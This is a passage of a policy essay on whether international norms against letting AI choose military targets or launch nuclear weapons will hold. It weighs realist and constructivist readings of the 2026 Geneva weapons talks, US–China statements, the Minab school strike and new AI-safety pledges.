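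They counted landmines among the successes in 2022. The exits since then do not contradict their theory, because they also warned that a limit can fail when circumstances change. The treaty's wording was as clear in 2025 as in 1997, but mines had come to look more useful to countries near Russia.

Delegating the choice of military targets to AI scores poorly on most of these criteria:

- **Perceived horribleness** is mixed. States have banned blinding lasers and bullets that leave glass in the body because of the injuries they cause, but a bomb causes the same injuries whoever chose the target. Many people find the idea of a machine deciding to kill repugnant, and the danger of escalation at machine speed also counts under this heading.
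- **Military value**, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the most important factor, is high wherever speed or the number of targets matters.
- **Clarity** is low. They observe that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas". "A person must decide" is just as short, but it leaves open how much deciding the person has to do. Rules that allowed a weapon for some purposes and not others, such as those on submarines and bombers, broke down in wartime, and a norm that permits AI to advise but not to decide is a rule of this kind.
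- **Ability to comply** and **verification** are both weak. Officers can slip into automatic approval without meaning to, and the records would not show it.
- **The number of states** that would have to agree is large, since many armies can buy or build targeting software.

A norm against handing nuclear launch decisions to AI does much better. People readily fear a machine that could start a nuclear war, the rule is fairly clear, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Verification matters less because most governments don't want to automate the decision.

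Timing also favours the nuclear rule. Lamberth and Scharre point out that armed forces find it easier to give up a weapon before they depend on it. Armed forces can still do so with AI in launch decisions, but many already use AI to find targets.

For firms such as banks, profit replaces military value among the criteria, and regulators make verification easier. Automated lending might therefore be easier to restrict than automated targeting, even though fewer people find it horrifying.

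### The norms that never formed

All four cases are bans that were successfully established, so they make such bans look easier to achieve than they are. To use invented numbers, if campaigners tried to ban 50 profitable practices, succeeded with ten, and six of those bans lasted, the success rate would be 60% among the bans but only 12% among all the attempts. The true rate is unknown because nobody has a reliable list of failed attempts.

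Some failed proposals for bans are on record. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but France and others refused. Histories of broken norms rarely include this case because no norm was ever established. Many other ideas for bans probably never reached a conference.

Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge this problem. They chose Britain's campaign because it was the most extreme example, and they found only one case that clearly met their definition of costly moral action. They recommend also studying cases where governments considered acting but did not, such as the Allies' decision not to bomb Auschwitz. Without such cases, nobody can tell whether close elections and a determined religious minority usually lead to costly moral action or happened to do so once.

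The bias can also run the other way. People may overlook a norm that works so well that nobody tries to break it, and a list of famous bans will then include too many troubled ones. This matters most for decisions that no government has tried to hand to AI, where restraint could come from a norm or from a lack of interest.

Whether a ban seems to have worked also depends on when it is judged. In 2021 the mine ban would have looked like a lasting success. In the late 1840s a fair observer would have called Britain's campaign against the slave trade a failure. After forty years of British effort, traders were still shipping more than 78,000 slaves a year from West Africa, only slightly fewer than at the peak in the 1780s.

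## Does realism predict the norm's failure? The record so far

In late 2026 the norm against delegation is much younger than the campaign against the slave trade was in the 1840s. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but armies have used AI to find targets on a large scale for only a few years. With so short a record, people rely on theory to predict what comes next. Realism does not necessarily predict failure, because realists disagree about when states will break a norm.

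### What different realists should expect

Offensive realists should expect the norm to fail wherever delegation gives a military edge and survive elsewhere. They should also expect weaker states to support the norm eagerly, since it would take an advantage away from stronger ones.

Defensive realists should expect somewhat more restraint. A government that mainly wants security will keep people in charge where handing decisions to AI would endanger the government itself, and it may accept mutual limits if it can check on its rivals. But Waltz also argued that states copy the military methods of their most successful competitors, because they fall behind if they don't. If AI targeting wins battles, defensive realists should expect it to spread even among governments that dislike it.

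Other scholars, including the economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientist Robert Gilpin, argued that international rules last when one dominant state gains enough from them to uphold them. If this hegemonic stability theory is right, the norm needs a powerful sponsor more than retaliation in kind. The sponsor may well exempt itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. A similar bargain on AI could keep autonomous weapons from small states and armed groups while leaving the United States and China free to use them.

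| Decision | Offensive realists | Defensive realists | Hegemonic stability theorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons | People keep it, because automation gains little | People keep it, because an error could destroy the state that made it | People keep it if the United States backs the norm |
| Letting weapons choose targets alone | Strong armies refuse limits | Limits last only if rivals can check on each other | Limits bind weaker states at most |
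| Approving targets that AI proposes | Review shrinks as the software improves | Rivals copy whichever army does it best | Review lasts only if the United States insists on it |

The realist views in the columns differ more in their reasons than in their forecasts, so the record can do little to settle arguments between them. It is more useful for judging whether norms restrain states at all.

### A test, and how much each result would prove

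If norms only reflect states' interests, states should refrain from handing decisions to AI only where doing so would gain them little. A state that held back despite a real disadvantage to itself would be evidence against that view.

The test works only if someone estimates a state's gain before seeing what it does. Otherwise a realist can explain any restraint by saying the state must have had little to gain. Waltz also insisted that his theory explained broad patterns and could not predict a particular government's decisions, so one unexpected decision would not refute it.

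Some results are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely. The first is that norms only reflect states' interests, and the second is that norms also restrain states in their own right. On either view, the chance that governments will keep people in charge of nuclear launches is about 95%, so seeing them do it should not change this person's mind. The chance that a state will give up a real advantage might be 10% on the first view and 40% on the second. Seeing that happen should raise the person's confidence in the second view from 50% to 80%.

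A state that would benefit from handing decisions to AI might be 90% likely to do so if norms only reflect interests, and still 60% likely if norms can restrain states, since many norms fail or take decades to form. Seeing a state do so should therefore raise confidence in the realist view only from 50% to 60%. With these invented numbers, one clear case of a state holding back against its own interests would outweigh three ordinary breaches.

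### Nuclear launch and the promises that reached paper

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia and China did not join them. In May 2024 a US State Department official publicly urged both to make the same commitment. China suspended arms control talks with Washington that July over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Even so, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

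Realists would say these governments promised to do what they already wanted to do, since automating launch would gain them little and could destroy them. Constructivists can answer that the promise gives critics something to quote if a later government changes its mind. Both may be right, but neither signatory is known to have had a reason to break the Lima statement, so the fact that they kept it isn't evidence for either side.

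The 2022 pledge is more interesting because it also covers the steps that inform a decision, where AI is useful. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates, Daryl Kimball quoted two commanders of US nuclear forces. One said in October 2024 that advanced AI provides "decision advantage". The other, the current commander, said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission, where it helps interpret vast amounts of data.

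If the command accepted slower analysis so that people could check the AI's work independently, it showed restraint even though that slowed its work. If analysts merely passed on the AI's output, the pledge failed when keeping it would have meant slower analysis. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening, and an official could describe either as human involvement.

Presidents Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026, and the written results differ from what they reportedly agreed orally. After Xi visited Washington in September, China published a list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list does not mention nuclear launch or human control of weapons.

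They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke at one point in the interview of "any military decisions" and at another only of a "major military operation". In China's account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. Voice of America noted that month that the written statements released after the talks did not mention the military understanding. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

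A realist would notice that the White House put in writing, in 2024, the commitment that requires almost no sacrifice, which is to keep launch decisions with people. Keeping people in every military decision would require much more, and the commitment to do so rests on a finance minister's television interview. This pattern fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that states readily sign agreements that require little of them.

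But the two promises also came from different American presidents. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and a president with other views might have put the broader promise in writing. Trump and Xi also planned to meet again in December, so the understanding may be unfinished. Even if both sides followed it exactly, a commander could personally order an operation and let software choose a thousand targets.

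### Geneva: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons.

Most of them wanted a binding agreement. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Worldwide, the group counts 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). The opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, which argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, as The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

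The proposals differed on how long talks should last and whether the result should be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The chair proposed two years. Britain, France and Germany would have left the legal status open, and the United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding agreement.

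Løvold (2026) recounts the drafting almost hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by Lex International, which campaigns for international law. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol", the CCW's name for its binding agreements on particular weapons. On Friday the drafters tried "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define.

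At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, the drafters had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted the reference to prohibitions. The members then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. Because the process requires consensus, any member, including Russia and the United States, can veto the result.

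These positions fit offensive realism well. Two of the states with most to gain from these weapons weakened the text, and many supporters give up little by asking for a ban. Pakistan is a nuclear power that has called for a ban since 2013 and urged the conference to act, but even its position fits, because its larger and richer rival, India, would probably gain more from an arms race in autonomous weapons.

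But the consensus rule makes the failure less informative than it looks. If each of the 128 members were 99% likely to accept a binding mandate, and they decided independently, the chance that all would accept would be only about 28%. A conference can therefore fail even when nearly every member agrees. Its failure shows what a few objectors want, but very little about how the other members would behave under a treaty.

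A state may refuse a treaty without wanting to delegate decisions to AI. The law of war already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon, and the United States argues that existing law is enough. The Red Cross replies that this law does not deal adequately with the particular risks of autonomous weapons. A government could sincerely agree with the United States and still keep people in charge. The United States never joined the mine ban, but for years it mostly followed the ban's terms.

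The best evidence for a different reading is how hard Russia fought to keep the word "negotiate" out of the text. If international rules have as little influence as Mearsheimer argues, a government that intended to ignore them could have accepted the word. Russian diplomats apparently thought that even starting negotiations might hurt Russia later, through damage to its reputation or pressure from other states. A realist can reply that blocking a text takes little effort, so a state will do it to avoid even a minor harm. Both explanations fit what happened that night.

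Some officials were pleased with the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), although she accepted that others would view it more negatively. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, as welcoming a "significant step forward".

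Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms spread gives this view some support. They suggest that a norm rarely spreads fast until about a third of states accept it, and more than a third have long supported a binding agreement. But they add that a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain critical states, which here plainly include the United States and Russia.

Supporters could still write a treaty without the objectors, as supporters of a landmine ban did after a CCW conference in 1996 failed to agree on one. Such a treaty would allow a better test of realism. If the United States or Russia did not sign but still limited its autonomous weapons, and lost some military advantage by doing so, its interests alone would not explain that restraint well.

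### Autonomy on the battlefield

A realist would expect the norm to break first in Ukraine, because both armies there have an unusually clear reason to hand decisions to AI. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and the drone can then finish an attack on a moving target only if it can find the target itself. According to The Straits Times, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a US group that works on risks from AI, told Reuters that the media had reported early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

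Activists quoted by ABC News also say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but not widely. Their slow spread could be a sign of restraint, or it could mean that the drones are still unreliable or expensive. A case would count against realism only if an army had autonomous drones that worked well, needed them, and still chose not to use them, and nobody has documented such a case.

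### The Iran war and the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Maven system helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much trust in AI.

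Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any (The Next Web, 2026). As of 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

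A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate suggests delegation but doesn't prove it, because many officers can review targets at once. With 50 reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could get 72 minutes of one officer's attention, compared with less than three minutes if there were only two reviewers. Officers may also have examined many of the targets before the war began. The number of reviewers and the information they could see are therefore better evidence of whether decisions were delegated than the speed is.

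Realists can cite the Department of Defense's decision in April, while the school strike was still under investigation, to approve the doctrine that allows AI a wider role in targeting. A government that follows its interests will keep using AI for targeting if the speed wins battles and the victims of mistakes are foreigners. The people who had chosen to rely on AI did not suffer from the strike as they would have from an accident in their own systems.

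On the strongest other reading, the norm seems at least to shape what officials are willing to say in public. Amodei defended himself by saying that a person decides whom to kill, not by arguing that a machine may. American officials also say that a person decides. This defence suggests that they still recognize a norm. Congress also held a hearing on AI targeting in September, as Oliverio reported.

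But Krasner's organized hypocrisy would produce the same statements, so they cannot show that the norm restrains anyone. Perhaps nobody broke the norm, also. If the file on the school was out of date, a careful officer relying on it might have approved the strike without AI. We could use the Minab strike to distinguish between these readings only if investigators published how long the review took, what information the reviewers had, and who ignored which warnings.

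### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Two initiatives in November 2026 dealt with AI safety in general and only partly with who makes decisions. On 9 November France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It would therefore be hard to show that a signatory had clearly breached the text, or to justify a penalty.

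The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Realists would expect the two strongest AI powers to stay out, but interests explain the companies' choices less well, since OpenAI signed and Google, its competitor, did not. Signing required so little, though, that public relations may explain the difference.

Anthropic's earlier refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons is much better evidence of costly restraint, because the company says the resulting blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars. But Anthropic is a firm, and realism is a theory about states. Hegemonic stability theorists would give more weight to the fact that the United States, the state best placed to sponsor the norm, imposed the penalty.

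On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that countries agree to keep people in control of AI at all times. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks could help expose a breach, but the planned subjects do not include penalties.

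A realist would say that Britain is behind the United States and China in AI, so it has good reason to want a rule that slows the leaders. A more hopeful reading is that vague agreements sometimes come before strict ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol, adopted two years later, did. The compact is still only a proposal, and it fits both readings.

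Britain could produce better evidence by acting alone. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If Parliament instead required that people, not AI, make certain decisions while foreign companies and armies automated theirs, Britain would be accepting the norm's disadvantages before anyone else had agreed to keep it.
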